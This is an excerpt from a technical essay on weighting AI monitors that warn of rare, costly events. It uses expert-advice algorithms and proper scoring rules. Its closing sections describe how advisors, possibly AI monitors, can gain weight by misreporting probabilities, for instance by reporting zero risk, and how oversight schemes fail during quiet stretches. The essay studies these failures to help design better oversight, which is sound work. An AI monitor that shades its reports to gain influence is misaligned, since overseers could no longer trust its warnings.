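| 1 | T^0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | T^0.67 | 8 times |
| 0.25 | T^0.8 | 32 times |
| 0.1 | T^0.91 | about 2,000 times |

If ε is 0.1, an overseer with 10,000 rounds of experience would need about 20 million rounds to halve its regret per round, so a theorem that this regret tends to zero offers little reassurance.

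Regret need not grow with T if the losses keep the same distribution throughout and the best advisor leads the next by an average of Δ per round. For ε = 1, Shibukawa and Ito prove that the best possible total regret is of order θ(ln K)/Δ. The detector leads the "nothing happens" advisor by 0.08 per round, so this formula gives a regret of about 1,370. The square-root rate exceeds that figure after about 17,000 rounds.

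### Why no overseer can learn faster

To prove that nobody can beat the minimax rate, Shibukawa and Ito construct a pool of advisors whose records are almost always identical. It works as follows:

1. One advisor, chosen secretly, never loses anything.
2. In each round, every other advisor independently loses a large amount B with probability q, and otherwise loses nothing.
3. The overseer sees every advisor's loss. A single loss proves that an advisor isn't the safe one.
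4. A quiet round is almost no evidence. If q is 1/10,000, a fallible advisor gets through a round without loss with probability 0.9999 and the safe one with probability 1, so the odds between them shift by one part in 10,000.
5. After n rounds, a fallible advisor still has a clean record with probability of about e^(−qn). In a pool of K, about K × e^(−qn) fallible advisors still look perfect. That number falls to one when n reaches (ln K)/q.

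Identifying the safe advisor therefore takes on the order of (ln K)/q rounds. If q is 1/10,000, this is about 11,000 rounds for three advisors, 46,000 for 100 and 69,000 for 1,000. Until then, the overseer must give some weight to fallible advisors, which each lose an average of qB per round. Multiplying this average loss by the number of rounds gives a regret of order B ln K, which grows by roughly one full-sized loss each time the pool becomes 2.7 times larger.

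The formal proof, which requires at least four advisors, compares this pool with one in which every advisor is fallible. Over the first (ln K)/(8q) rounds, the two pools' records are so similar that the overseer can't reliably tell which advisor is safe, or whether any is. Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how well anyone can identify one of K possibilities from limited evidence, then implies that for at least one choice of the safe advisor, the overseer must place an average of at least an eighth of its weight on the wrong advisors.

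If B is 1,000 and q is 1/10,000, each fallible advisor has the same pattern of losses as the "nothing happens" advisor. For three advisors, we can calculate directly how much the overseer can gain by learning. Until a fallible advisor has a loss, the overseer can do no better than guess among those without losses.

| Rounds | Chance that both fallible advisors have failed | Expected loss if the overseer picks one advisor and never switches | Expected loss of the best possible overseer |
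|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 67 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 667 | 488 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 6,667 | 833 |

Weighting advisors by their record saves almost none of the loss over the first 1,000 rounds, about a quarter over 10,000, and nearly 90% over 100,000. The best possible overseer's loss levels off at 833 because B is fixed. The general rate is higher, at 3,300, because in the worst case for a given θ, large losses become rarer and larger as the number of rounds grows.

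The calculation also helps estimate the constants that the rate leaves out, which the general proofs barely constrain. For four advisors over 10,000 rounds with θ at 100, Shibukawa and Ito prove a minimum regret of about 26 and derive an explicit upper bound of about 31,000 for one of Moulin and colleagues' algorithms. The rate, about 1,200, lies between them, but the proofs alone allow the true figure to be far from it. In the three-advisor pool, the minimum is 488, and Freund and Schapire's bound shows that an overseer that knows B can keep its regret below about 1,100. A figure near 1,000 is therefore a reasonable guide for losses like those in the running example, though not for every heavy-tailed case.

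Most differences between real pools and this one make learning harder. A quiet round is uninformative here, but in the running example it can mislead the overseer, because the detector's false alarms count against it. No real advisor is perfectly safe, so one miss isn't conclusive. Suppose a detector catches 90% of costly events, and the overseer wants 20-to-1 evidence that the figure is 90% and not 80%. The overseer would need to see about 80 costly events on average, or 800,000 rounds, unless it can find or stage more informative rounds.

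Learning is often easier in practice than in the construction, because the construction's fallible advisors fail separately, while real monitors often face the same costly event in the same round. If a pool contains 99 advisors that never warn and one that catches everything, the first costly event exposes all 99 at once. The average wait for that event is 1/q, or 10,000 rounds, instead of the 46,000 that (ln K)/q gives for 100 advisors.

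### When few advisors err at once

Errors can also be rare in the sense that only a few advisors make one in any given round. Kwon and Perchet (2015), in *Gains and Losses Are Fundamentally Different in Regret Minimization*, consider pools of K advisors in which at most s have any loss in the same round. One of their examples is a computer network in which a single server failure affects only a few of the possible routes. They prove that exponential weights can keep regret at or below

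√(2sT ln K / K) + ln K

for losses between 0 and 1. With s fixed, the first term falls as the pool grows. For 100 advisors, of which at most one errs at a time, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 35, compared with 152 from the standard formula. For 1,000 advisors it is about 19.

If at most s of the K advisors incur a loss in any round, and each loses at most 1, the whole pool loses at most sT over T rounds. The best advisor can't lose more than the average, which is at most sT/K, so a large pool must contain a very good advisor. Substituting sT/K into a bound that depends on the best advisor's loss gives the result. Kwon and Perchet also prove that the main term of the resulting bound is of the best possible order when the pool is large and the number of rounds is much larger still.

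This helps an overseer with many monitors that each fail on different cases, as long as the failures cause only small losses. If a single error can cause a loss of 1,000, both terms in the bound become 1,000 times larger. The bound for 100 advisors then rises from 35 to about 35,000, while an advisor that fails once in 10,000 rounds has an expected loss of only 1,000 over the same period.

Adding advisors would reduce the first term but increase the second. With 100 advisors, the ln K term is a negligible 4.6 when the largest possible loss from an error is 1, but about 4,600 when it is 1,000. Shibukawa and Ito's construction shows that an overseer can't avoid regret of that order. With 100 advisors and q at 1/10,000, two of them fail in the same round only about once in 20,000 rounds. The overseer still has to wait for the fallible advisors to fail one by one.

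## How far should one large error move the weights?

The choice of learning rate matters far more when a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm than when all errors are about equally harmful.

| Learning rate | One miss multiplies an advisor's weight by | 100 false alarms multiply the detector's weight by | 10,000 false alarms multiply the alarmist's weight by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.74 |
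| 0.0015 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.1 | e^(−100) | 0.00005 | e^(−1000) |

The standard guarantee leads to the lowest rate for 10,000 rounds with losses of up to 1,000. At that rate, a miss removes only 3% of an advisor's weight, and the overseer is just as slow to reduce the alarmist's weight. If the overseer picks an advisor at random in proportion to the weights, following the alarmist adds about 3,000 to its loss over those rounds, three times the expected loss of the "nothing happens" advisor.

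At a learning rate of 0.1, one miss ends an advisor's influence. That seems right for an advisor that never warns, but it is wrong for a good detector that had bad luck. Suppose an overseer has two detectors that fail independently, one catching 90% of costly events and the other 50%. When only one of them catches an event, it is the worse detector one time in ten. If that happens the first time their results differ, the overseer drops the better detector, and it takes another 22,000 rounds on average before an event corrects the mistake. A Bayesian who knew the two catch rates, but not which detector had which, would treat that first event as 9 to 1 evidence in favor of the detector that caught it. A learning rate of about 0.002 gives those odds, while a rate of 0.1 gives odds of e^100 to 1.

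The middle rate is therefore about right. It is also the rate that Orabona's formula gives when the overseer knows that exactly one costly event will occur in 10,000 rounds. Few overseers know that, so researchers have looked for rules that set the rate from the losses.

### Rates that adjust to past losses

AdaHedge, which de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) present in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, sets

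learning rate = (ln K) / (total mixability gap so far)

The *mixability gap* of a round is the overseer's expected loss plus (1/η) times the logarithm of the share-weighted average of e^(−η × loss). The proof of the standard guarantee uses the gap's upper bound, which is η/8 per round for losses between 0 and 1, whereas AdaHedge measures the actual gap. The gap is large when much of the weight was on advisors that did much worse than the others, and the overseer's regret is at most twice the sum of the gaps over all rounds. Multiplying every loss by 1,000 leaves AdaHedge's weights unchanged, so the overseer doesn't need to know the largest loss in advance.

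In the running example, this rule makes the early problem worse. The alarmist drops out within a few rounds, and from then on the detector's false alarms are the only losses. The total gap stays below 1, so the learning rate settles near 1.5. After five false alarms, around round 500, the detector's share is below 0.1%, the level at which the overseer stops checking its warnings. There is a 95% chance that no costly event has occurred by then. With a fixed rate of 0.1, the detector's share took until round 6,900 to fall below 0.1%.

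Suppose the first costly event comes in round 5,000 and the detector warns, but the overseer ignores the warning and loses 1,000. The total gap jumps from about 0.7 to about 950, and the learning rate falls to about 0.0012. AdaHedge recomputes every weight from total losses at the new rate, so the detector's 50 old false alarms have almost no effect on its weight. The detector gets 75% of the weight and the "nothing happens" advisor 25%. AdaHedge reaches a sensible rate only after the overseer has suffered a miss.

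The total gap never shrinks, so the rate never rises again. De Rooij and colleagues warn of a "nasty feedback loop" in which a few hard early rounds lower the rate, the lower rate flattens the weights, and the flatter weights produce larger gaps that lower the rate further than it should go. Their remedy, FlipFlop, alternates between AdaHedge and following the advisor with the lowest total loss. That wouldn't help here, because the advisor that never warns has the lowest total loss until its first miss.

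*Squint* avoids settling on one rate. Koolen and van Erven (2015), in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games*, average over all rates from 0 to 1/2 and give each advisor a weight proportional to the average of

η × e^(ηR − η²V)

Here R is the overseer's total loss minus the advisor's. The advisor's *relative loss* in a round is its loss minus the overseer's expected loss, and V is the sum of the squares of these relative losses. When an advisor's losses differ greatly from the overseer's, V grows and the high rates contribute less to the advisor's weight. If one advisor is clearly best and the weights concentrate on it, its V stops growing, and so does the bound on regret.

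Squint requires losses between 0 and 1. Dividing by 1,000 satisfies that, but the highest rate in the average is then 0.0005 in the original units, and a single miss can shift the odds between two advisors by a factor of only about 2. The guarantee suffers too. Luo (2026), in *A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm*, writes it out with a final term of

5 ln(1 + K(1 + 2 ln(T + 1)))

For three advisors and 10,000 rounds, this is about 20, or 20,000 in the original units. The corresponding terms for AdaHedge total about 3,500. Luo's variant replaces each advisor's V with a shared one. This is better for some loss sequences and worse for others, but the final term remains.

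### Losses larger than any before

Other researchers have tried to protect the weights from a loss of unexpected size. Moulin and colleagues describe two such devices. Ashok Cutkosky's, from 2019, shrinks all the losses in a round by the same factor:

(largest loss before this round) / (largest loss up to and including this round)

Each loss is then capped at the largest earlier loss before it enters the update. The cap seems to have a minor effect, because each reduction is no larger than the rise in the maximum, so the reductions over a whole run add up to at most the largest loss.

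In the running example, the alarmist's false alarms set the record loss at 1 before the first costly event, so the update counts the first miss as a loss of 1, the same as a single false alarm. The second miss counts in full, but the second costly event comes after 20,000 rounds on average. A one-off adjustment of 999 is small beside the worst-case bound of 74,000, but it is about as much as the "nothing happens" advisor loses, on average, in 10,000 rounds.

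Laurent Orseau and Marcus Hutter proposed the second device in 2021. They observed that an algorithm may never recover from an update that is too extreme, so skipping the update is sometimes better. In practice, skipping has much the same effect after a first miss as Cutkosky's device.

Moulin and colleagues combine the two ideas and apply them to each advisor separately. The overseer keeps a running total of each advisor's squared relative losses, along with a weighted total for the whole pool. Each advisor's learning rate is a constant divided by the square root of the larger of the two. If a relative loss exceeds 1 divided by that rate, the overseer leaves it out of the update (*truncation*). An extreme result for one advisor then doesn't force a low learning rate on all the others.

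### A truncation rule by hand

Shibukawa and Ito give a simpler rule for an overseer that already knows the two numbers describing the tail, ε and θ. In the running example ε is 1 and the average squared loss θ is 100. Round t goes as follows:

1. Compute the scale β = (θt / (1 + ln K))^(1/(1+ε)). With ε at 1, this is the square root of θt / (1 + ln K).
2. Give each advisor a weight of e^(−total/β), where the total is its running tally from step 5. The learning rate is thus 1/β, and it falls as t grows.
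3. Act on the weights, learn the truth and compute each advisor's relative loss.
4. Replace any relative loss larger than β, in either direction, with zero.
5. Add what remains to each advisor's tally.

At round 5,000, after a quiet stretch, the scale is the square root of 500,000/2.0986, or about 488. The detector has given 50 false alarms, so its weight is e^(−50/488), or 0.90, compared with 1 for the "nothing happens" advisor. The alarmist's weight is about 0.00004. The detector still holds 47% of the total weight, and the "nothing happens" advisor holds 53%.

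Now a costly event occurs and the detector warns. The overseer's expected loss is about 53% of 1,000, or 526. The "nothing happens" advisor has a relative loss of 1,000 − 526 = 474, which counts because it is within the scale of 488. The detector's relative loss is −526, which is beyond the scale, so the overseer discards it. The two advisors' losses differ by 1,000, but only 474 of that enters the tallies. The weight of the "nothing happens" advisor is multiplied by e^(−474/488), or 0.38, and its share drops from 53% to 30%. Without truncation, its share would have dropped to 13%.

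The result depends heavily on when the first event comes.

| Round of first costly event | Scale β | Part of the 1,000 that counts | Share of "nothing happens" advisor, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 309 | 0 | 52%, 52% |
| 5,000 | 488 | 474 | 53%, 30% |
| 10,000 | 690 | 1,000 | 54%, 21% |

The rule discards the miss entirely before about round 4,700 and counts it in full from about round 5,850. There is a 37% chance of at least one costly event in the first 4,700 rounds.

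Even so, the rule protects well against the main danger, losing the detector during a quiet stretch. The learning rate falls so steadily that the detector's share would take more than 20 million quiet rounds to fall to 0.1%. But the alarmist also keeps its weight for longer. An overseer that picks advisors at random loses only about 40 by following the alarmist, but one that checks whenever more than 0.1% of the weight is behind a warning would check every round until about round 1,860.

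### When the scale comes from a quiet record

Shibukawa and Ito's main algorithm, which needs neither ε nor θ, builds the scale from the relative losses seen so far. If the current scale is s, a relative loss of size x raises it by

min(x²/s, x) / (1 + ln K)

Ordinary values therefore add to the scale through their squares, and extreme ones only in proportion to their size. With the scale at 7, a relative loss of 1,000 raises it to about 480, whereas the square-root total that Moulin and colleagues use would rise to about 1,000. This smaller increase allows one algorithm to achieve the minimax rate for every ε. As in the method of Moulin and colleagues, each advisor has its own scale, which can't be smaller than one computed for the whole pool.

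In a quiet stretch, however, false alarms are the only losses that can set the scale. After 50 of them, the detector's scale is about 7, compared with 488 under the known-parameter rule, and its share of the weight is well under 1%. When the first costly event arrives, the detector's relative loss of nearly −1,000 is beyond even the new scale, so the algorithm discards it. The detector still recovers a substantial share because, as under AdaHedge, the scale has jumped and 50 false alarms hardly matter at the new scale. The miss therefore helps the detector almost entirely by lowering the learning rate, rather than by serving as evidence about who was right.

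An overseer discards useful information if it uses an algorithm that needs no prior knowledge, although needing none is normally an advantage. The overseer may not know how often large losses occur, but it usually has some idea of how large one would be. The known-parameter rule shows how much even a rough estimate helps before the first loss.

### Why the proofs can afford truncation

If a relative loss x is larger than β, then x/β is more than 1, so x is less than x²/β. The overseer therefore discards at most x²/β in a round, and an assumed bound on the average of x² limits the average amount discarded. With θ at 100, the average squared relative loss is at most 400, so at round 5,000 the average amount discarded per advisor is at most 400/488, or 0.82 per round. Over T rounds, these amounts add up to order √(θT ln K), the same order as the regret that no algorithm can avoid, so truncation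 increases regret by at most a constant factor.

That average combines nearly all rounds, in which the overseer discards nothing, with the rare high-loss rounds, in which it discards several hundred and which are the ones it cares about. The constants are also large. With them included, Shibukawa and Ito's bound for the known-parameter rule is about 40,000 for the running example over 10,000 rounds, or 40 times what the "nothing happens" advisor expects to lose. Moulin and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every sequence of losses, not only on average, but it grows with the squares of the relative losses that occur, so a miss raises both the bound and the regret.

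The known-parameter rule also requires the overseer to supply θ. If the overseer sets θ to 1, perhaps because it estimated the figure from a quiet period, the scale is a tenth of what it should be. The rule then discards every miss made only by the "nothing happens" advisor until about round 22,000, by which time false alarms have cut the detector's share to about 10%. If the overseer sets θ to 10,000, the scale is ten times too large, and the overseer loses about 1,650 over 10,000 rounds by following the alarmist, compared with about 40 under the correct θ. Guessing too high is the safer mistake here, since each false alarm does little harm and the overseer can still learn from a miss.

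Getting ε wrong does subtler damage, as Shibukawa and Ito show with a loss sequence designed to exploit the algorithms of Moulin and colleagues, which build their scale from squares. The first half of the run contains, on average, one round in which a random advisor has a huge loss and another has an equally large gain. In the second half, one advisor is slightly better than the rest in every round. The algorithms correctly discard these extreme values, but the squares stay in the scale. This makes the learning rate too low in the second half, so the overseer takes far too long to find the better advisor. With ε at 0.5, the regret is multiplied by the sixth root of the number of advisors, K, which is about 2.8 when K is 512.

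### Noise or evidence?

Both groups ran experiments, and the results agree with their theory. Moulin and colleagues tested pools of 15 to 135 advisors in which one advisor was better than the rest by 1 in every round, and each advisor had rare spikes of random sign. The spikes ranged in size from about 67 in the smallest pool to about 600 in the largest. AdaHedge, Squint and a version of exponential weights did considerably worse than the truncating algorithms, even though the experimenters gave the last two the largest loss in advance. With spikes of size 2, the methods performed similarly except Squint, which did worse.

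Shibukawa and Ito ran their own loss sequence 100 times for 10,000 rounds with pools of 16 to 512 advisors. With ε at 0.5, the older truncating algorithms' regret rose with pool size, while the new algorithms' regret stayed lower and nearly flat. In a second test, one advisor had a steady lead and there were random spikes throughout. The new FTRL algorithm again did better in every pool except the smallest.

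These results are hard to apply to oversight. In every test, the spikes fell on good and bad advisors alike and were as likely to be gains as losses. They carried no information about which advisor was best, so ignoring them was correct. In the running example, the small, frequent losses are misleading and the rare large ones are informative. Shibukawa and Ito's own lower bound, which has one safe advisor, also relies on a case of this kind. Their truncating algorithms are optimal there too, but only up to a constant factor, and the experiments don't measure how large that factor is.

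Robust statistics can serve an overseer badly, as another algorithm in the same paper shows. It is designed for losses that follow one fixed distribution. It splits the record into blocks, averages each advisor's losses within each block, and follows the advisor with the lowest median of those averages, so an extreme loss can distort only its own block's average. For three advisors and 10,000 rounds there are 11 blocks, and the "nothing happens" advisor has a median of zero until at least six of them contain a costly event. An overseer using this rule would follow that advisor for roughly the first 76,000 rounds, through seven or eight costly events. The constants in the algorithm's guarantee are large enough to allow this.

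Truncation keeps an overseer from overreacting to a costly event that its detector missed. Suppose such an event occurs in round 500, and only the alarmist warned of it, as it does every round. Neither the detector nor the "nothing happens" advisor gave a warning. Under the known-parameter rule without truncation, the alarmist's share would jump from 2% to 93%, and it would keep the largest share for about 500 rounds of needless checks. With truncation, its share stays at about 2%. The rule is right to discard most of the event's effect, because the event is weak evidence for an advisor that always warns.

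The overseer can get much of that protection without discarding evidence if it knows roughly how large a loss a miss causes. It can start the scale at 1,000, as though 21,000 rounds had already passed. No loss in the running example then exceeds the scale, so truncation never happens and the overseer can learn from the first miss. Whenever that miss comes, it cuts the weight of the "nothing happens" advisor by about 60%. If the detector and the "nothing happens" advisor both miss an event in round 500, the alarmist's share rises from 23% to 45%. The drawback is a slower start. An overseer picking advisors at random loses a little over 400 to the alarmist early on, up from about 40, but that is less than half the loss from one miss.

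## How should forecasts of rare events be scored?

An overseer that receives only warnings or silence has to work out the probability that each one implies. In the running example, the chance of a costly event is about 1 in 112 after a warning and about 1 in 99,000 after silence. If the detector reports these probabilities instead, the overseer can compare them directly with its threshold for checking, 1 in 1,001. Another overseer with different costs can use the same forecasts with its own threshold.

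Asking for probabilities also changes what counts as an error. A detector that reports a 1 in 112 chance of an event isn't wrong when the event doesn't happen, because that is the expected result 111 times out of 112. The overseer needs a score that reflects this.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the forecast and on what happened. It is *proper* if advisors who report what they really believe get the lowest penalty they can expect, judging by those beliefs. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The two best-known strictly proper rules are

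squared (Brier) penalty = (p − y)²

logarithmic penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

The squared penalty for a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability of a costly event and y is 1 if one occurs and 0 if not. If an advisor believes the probability is b, its expected penalty is (p − b)² + b(1 − b), which is smallest when p equals b.

The absolute error, the distance between p and y, isn't a proper score. If an advisor believes the chance of the event is b, its expected error is b + p(1 − 2b), so it does best by reporting zero whenever b is below one half. An overseer that used this score would encourage every detector to become a "nothing happens" advisor.

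The two proper rules score rare events very differently. Suppose a costly event occurs after one advisor gave it a chance of one in a million and another gave it one in 10,000. Their logarithmic penalties are about 13.8 and 9.2, but their squared penalties are almost equal, at 0.999998 and 0.9998. A fair comparison also has to include the quiet rounds, in which the more cautious advisor receives larger penalties. The table gives expected penalties over 10,000 rounds with one costly event.

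| Forecast | Logarithmic, costly event | Logarithmic, quiet rounds | Logarithmic, total | Squared, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one in a million | 13.8 | 0.01 | 13.8 | 0.999998 |
| Always one in 10,000 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 10.2 | 0.9999 |
| Detector: 1 in 112 or 1 in 99,000 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 0.992 |

Both rules rank the detector first, but under the squared penalty its score differs from the others by less than 1%. The squared penalty for a single forecast is at most 1, so an advisor that gives zero probability to a disaster that then happens receives only the same penalty as it would for four forecasts of 50%.

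Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, helps explain the difference by interpreting the score as the average loss to users from relying on the forecast instead of knowing the outcome. Each user acts when the forecast probability passes a threshold, which differs between users. The squared penalty weights all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally, so thresholds below 0.1% get only 0.1% of the weight. The logarithmic penalty gives thresholds between one in a million and one in 1,000 as much weight as those between one in 1,000 and one half, so it serves an overseer with a threshold of 1 in 1,001 much better.

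### Updating weights by Bayes' rule

If the overseer runs exponential weights with the logarithmic penalty and a learning rate of 1, each advisor's weight is multiplied by e^(ln p) = p, where p is the probability the advisor gave to what happened. This is Bayes' rule, with each advisor as a hypothesis and its share of the weight as the probability of that hypothesis. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) credits Vladimir Vovk with the observation.

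The overseer forecasts the average of the advisors' forecasts, weighted by their shares, and its regret is at most ln K however many rounds there are. The proof in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) tracks the sum of the weights, W, as the proof of the standard guarantee does. But here the overseer's penalty in each round exactly equals the fall in ln W, because the probability it gave to what happened is W after the round divided by W before it. This removes the ηT/8 term, which grew with the number of rounds, and leaves only ln K.

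For three advisors, the limit is about 1.1, whether the run lasts ten rounds or a billion. The standard guarantee gave a limit of 74 over 10,000 rounds, even when each loss was at most 1.

This method also does much to solve the problem of the long quiet stretch. Over 6,900 quiet rounds, the detector's logarithmic penalties add up to about 0.69. That halves its weight relative to an advisor that always forecasts zero, which is about as large a reduction as the evidence supports. A penalty of 1 for every false alarm had shifted the weights by a factor of 1,000.

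If a costly event then occurs and the detector had warned of it, the detector's weight rises by a factor of about 8,900 relative to an advisor that always assigns a probability of one in a million. Even if the detector had stayed silent, its relative weight would rise by a factor of 10, because its silence corresponded to a probability of 1 in 99,000.

These figures assume that the detector reports an accurate probability with each warning. If it reported 50% every time, each false alarm would halve its weight, and ten of them would cut it by a factor of about 1,000. If a detector gives warnings without probabilities, the overseer can supply them, but it needs the detector's catch rate from tests and an estimate of how often costly events occur.

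Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, prove that the limit of ln K holds for a squared penalty that adds the errors on both outcomes, as well as for the logarithmic score, and that no smaller constant is possible for the squared penalty. They tested their method on bookmakers' odds for 6,473 football matches and 10,087 tennis matches, and its total penalty stayed close to that of the best bookmaker. For rare events, however, the differences between advisors matter as much as the regret. The detector's expected lead over a constant forecast of one in 10,000 exceeds the limit for three advisors after about 2,900 rounds with the logarithmic score and about 690,000 rounds with the squared score.

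Under the logarithmic score, an advisor that forecasts exactly zero receives an infinite penalty if the event occurs, and its weight becomes zero permanently. This eliminates advisors that never look, but also a good detector whose software once rounded a small forecast down to zero. If every advisor reports zero and the event occurs, no weight remains and the update fails. The overseer can prevent this by raising any forecast below one in a million to that level, which limits the penalty to 13.8 and adds at most 0.01 to an advisor's total penalty over 10,000 quiet rounds. It should also cap forecasts at slightly below 1, since a single quiet round would otherwise eliminate an advisor that reported certainty.

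### The forecaster's dilemma

An overseer that cares mainly about disasters may be tempted to score advisors only on rounds that ended in disaster. People often judge forecasters this way. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

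*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to introduce a general problem. If people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. In the paper's simulation, a perfect forecaster knows the average around which an outcome will vary, and an "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5. Over all 10,000 cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. In the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, the figures are 2.12 and 1.61, so the extremist looks better. In the running example, an alarmist that always forecasts certainty would have no penalty on costly events, while the detector would have an average penalty of 5.4.

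A less obvious version of the mistake is to keep all the rounds but multiply the penalty by 1,000 when a costly event occurs. An advisor that believes the chance is b then has an expected penalty of

1,000 × b × (penalty if the event occurs) + (1 − b) × (penalty if it does not)

Dividing this by 1,000b + 1 − b doesn't change which report is best. The result is the ordinary expected penalty of an advisor that believes the chance is

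1,000b / (1,000b + 1 − b)

Because the original score is proper, the advisor gets its best expected score by reporting this inflated number. If its actual estimate is one in 10,000, it should report about 9%. An overseer that compared 9% with its threshold of 1 in 1,001 would check every round. It could correct for the inflation by dividing the reported odds by 1,000, but this would understate the risk if the advisor had reported its actual estimate. Lerch and colleagues credit Gneiting and Ranjan with the general result, which covers any weight that varies with the outcome.

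Choosing which rounds to score based on the forecast instead of the outcome can create other loopholes. Taggart imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems only when system A forecasts at least 20 mm. System A's operators can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. Similarly, if an overseer scored a monitor only on its high forecasts, the monitor could avoid being scored by keeping its forecasts just below the cutoff.

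### Proper scores that emphasize extremes

An overseer can emphasize severe cases without distorting forecasts if its advisors predict how much harm each round will do. Such a forecast implies a probability that harm will stay below any given level, and the overseer can apply the squared penalty to that probability at each level. It can then add up the penalties, giving more weight to the high levels. The total remains proper because the overseer fixes the weights before seeing the outcome. Another method, the *censored likelihood score*, applies the logarithmic score to severe outcomes individually and to all other outcomes as a group, using only their total probability. For a yes-or-no event, this reduces to the ordinary logarithmic score.

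Statisticians disagree about how much these weighted scores help. Lerch and colleagues found that they were generally no better than unweighted scores at identifying the better of two forecasts. Part of the reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If one of the two forecasts is exactly right, no test with the same rate of false positives identifies it more often than a test based on their total unweighted logarithmic scores.

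In one simulation, weighted scores favored the worse forecast. The true distribution had a heavy tail, each sample had 100 observations, and the scores emphasized outcomes above a high threshold. When no observation reached the threshold, the forecast that gave less probability to extreme outcomes scored better. An advisor that predicts "nothing happens" gains in the same way during a period without rare events.

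Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that these simulations couldn't show the benefit of weighting. In the test designed to favor weighted scores, both forecasts were correct outside the region of interest, so ignoring their performance there gained nothing. A weighted score helps when a forecast is good for severe outcomes but poor elsewhere, because an unweighted score might reject it. Both arguments seem right. An overseer might well have a monitor that judges severe incidents well and minor ones badly. Weighting would help identify it, but only after enough severe incidents had occurred.

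### Charging for the decision

The running example already charges 1,000 for a miss, which may look like the improper weighting described above. The difference is that the charge applies to the decision that the forecast leads to:

- 1,000 if a costly event occurs and the forecast was below 1 in 1,001
- 1 if nothing happens and the forecast was at or above 1 in 1,001
- 0 otherwise

An advisor gains nothing by inflating its forecast, because the threshold already takes the losses into account. If it believes the chance is one in 10,000 and reports this honestly, the overseer won't check, and the expected loss is 0.1. Reporting 9% would make the overseer check, raising the expected loss to almost 1. Lerch and colleagues note that any measure of gains and losses gives a proper score when used this way, provided the user makes the best decision for the forecast they receive.

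This score is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 1 in 112 and 1 in 2 lead to the same decision and receive the same penalty. It also penalizes the detector in full for every false alarm, which is why the detector lost its weight during the quiet stretch. An overseer can avoid both problems by using the logarithmic score to set the weights and the costs to set the threshold for checking. However, the advisor with the best logarithmic score may not be the one whose forecasts lead to the lowest-cost decisions at that threshold.

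### Advisors that shade their forecasts

Under a proper score, an advisor minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes, but if it wants influence, it may lie in order to be given more weight. This can matter even if an AI monitor doesn't aim for influence, because a developer who keeps copying the monitor with the most weight would select for the same behavior.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study advisors that try to maximize their expected weight after the next update. Each update multiplies an advisor's weight by a factor that depends on its report and the outcome. They show that honesty is the best strategy exactly when this factor is a proper score, with higher values better. One such factor is 1 − η × (squared penalty). Even colluding advisors could not increase their expected combined weight by lying. If the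 penalty is the absolute error instead, advisors round every forecast to 0 or 1, and no natural algorithm can make regret per round shrink to zero.

Bayesian updating fails this test. It multiplies an advisor's weight by the probability the advisor gave to what happened. If the advisor believes the chance of disaster is b and reports p, the expected value of this factor is bp + (1 − b)(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0 whenever b is below one half. An advisor that believes there is a 1% chance of disaster would maximize its expected weight by reporting no chance at all. Lowering the learning rate to 0.5 helps, but an advisor that believed the chance was one in 10,000 would still report about one in 100 million. An advisor that maximized the expected logarithm of its weight would report honestly, so the danger comes from advisors that will risk losing all their weight to gain slightly more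 in most rounds.

An advisor probably cares most about its share of the weight, which also depends on how its rivals do. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, show that this creates a reason to lie even when the factor is proper. Suppose an advisor's rivals all forecast zero. If the event occurs, they lose weight, so each unit of the advisor's own weight becomes a larger share of the total. The advisor therefore gains by overstating the risk. With three advisors and a learning rate of 0.5, one that believes the chance is 1% does best by reporting about 1.9%, compared with about 1.03% at a learning rate of 0.03.

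Freeman and colleagues remove this incentive by updating the shares directly:

new share = old share × (1 − η × relative loss)

The shares always add up to 1, and each advisor's new share is a linear function of its own proper loss, so honesty is the best strategy for an advisor that looks one round ahead. The regret is at most 2√(T ln K), or about 210 for three advisors over 10,000 rounds. This bound is too loose to be useful for rare events scored with the squared penalty, since an advisor that always forecasts zero has a total penalty of only about 1 over those rounds. The proof allows a tighter bound of about 2 when the learning rate is 0.5 and the advisors' penalties barely differ, but the detector's lead would take nearly 3 million rounds to grow that large.

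Advisors that plan further ahead are harder to keep honest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the top scorer wins everything. An event has a 50% chance. Alice correctly says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event occurs and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can win only by exaggerating. The paper also shows that a common family of learning rules, which limit how much any one report can change the weights, keeps sensible advisors' reports close to their true beliefs. That may not be close enough for rare events, because an advisor that can be off by one percentage point can report zero when it believes the risk is 1%.

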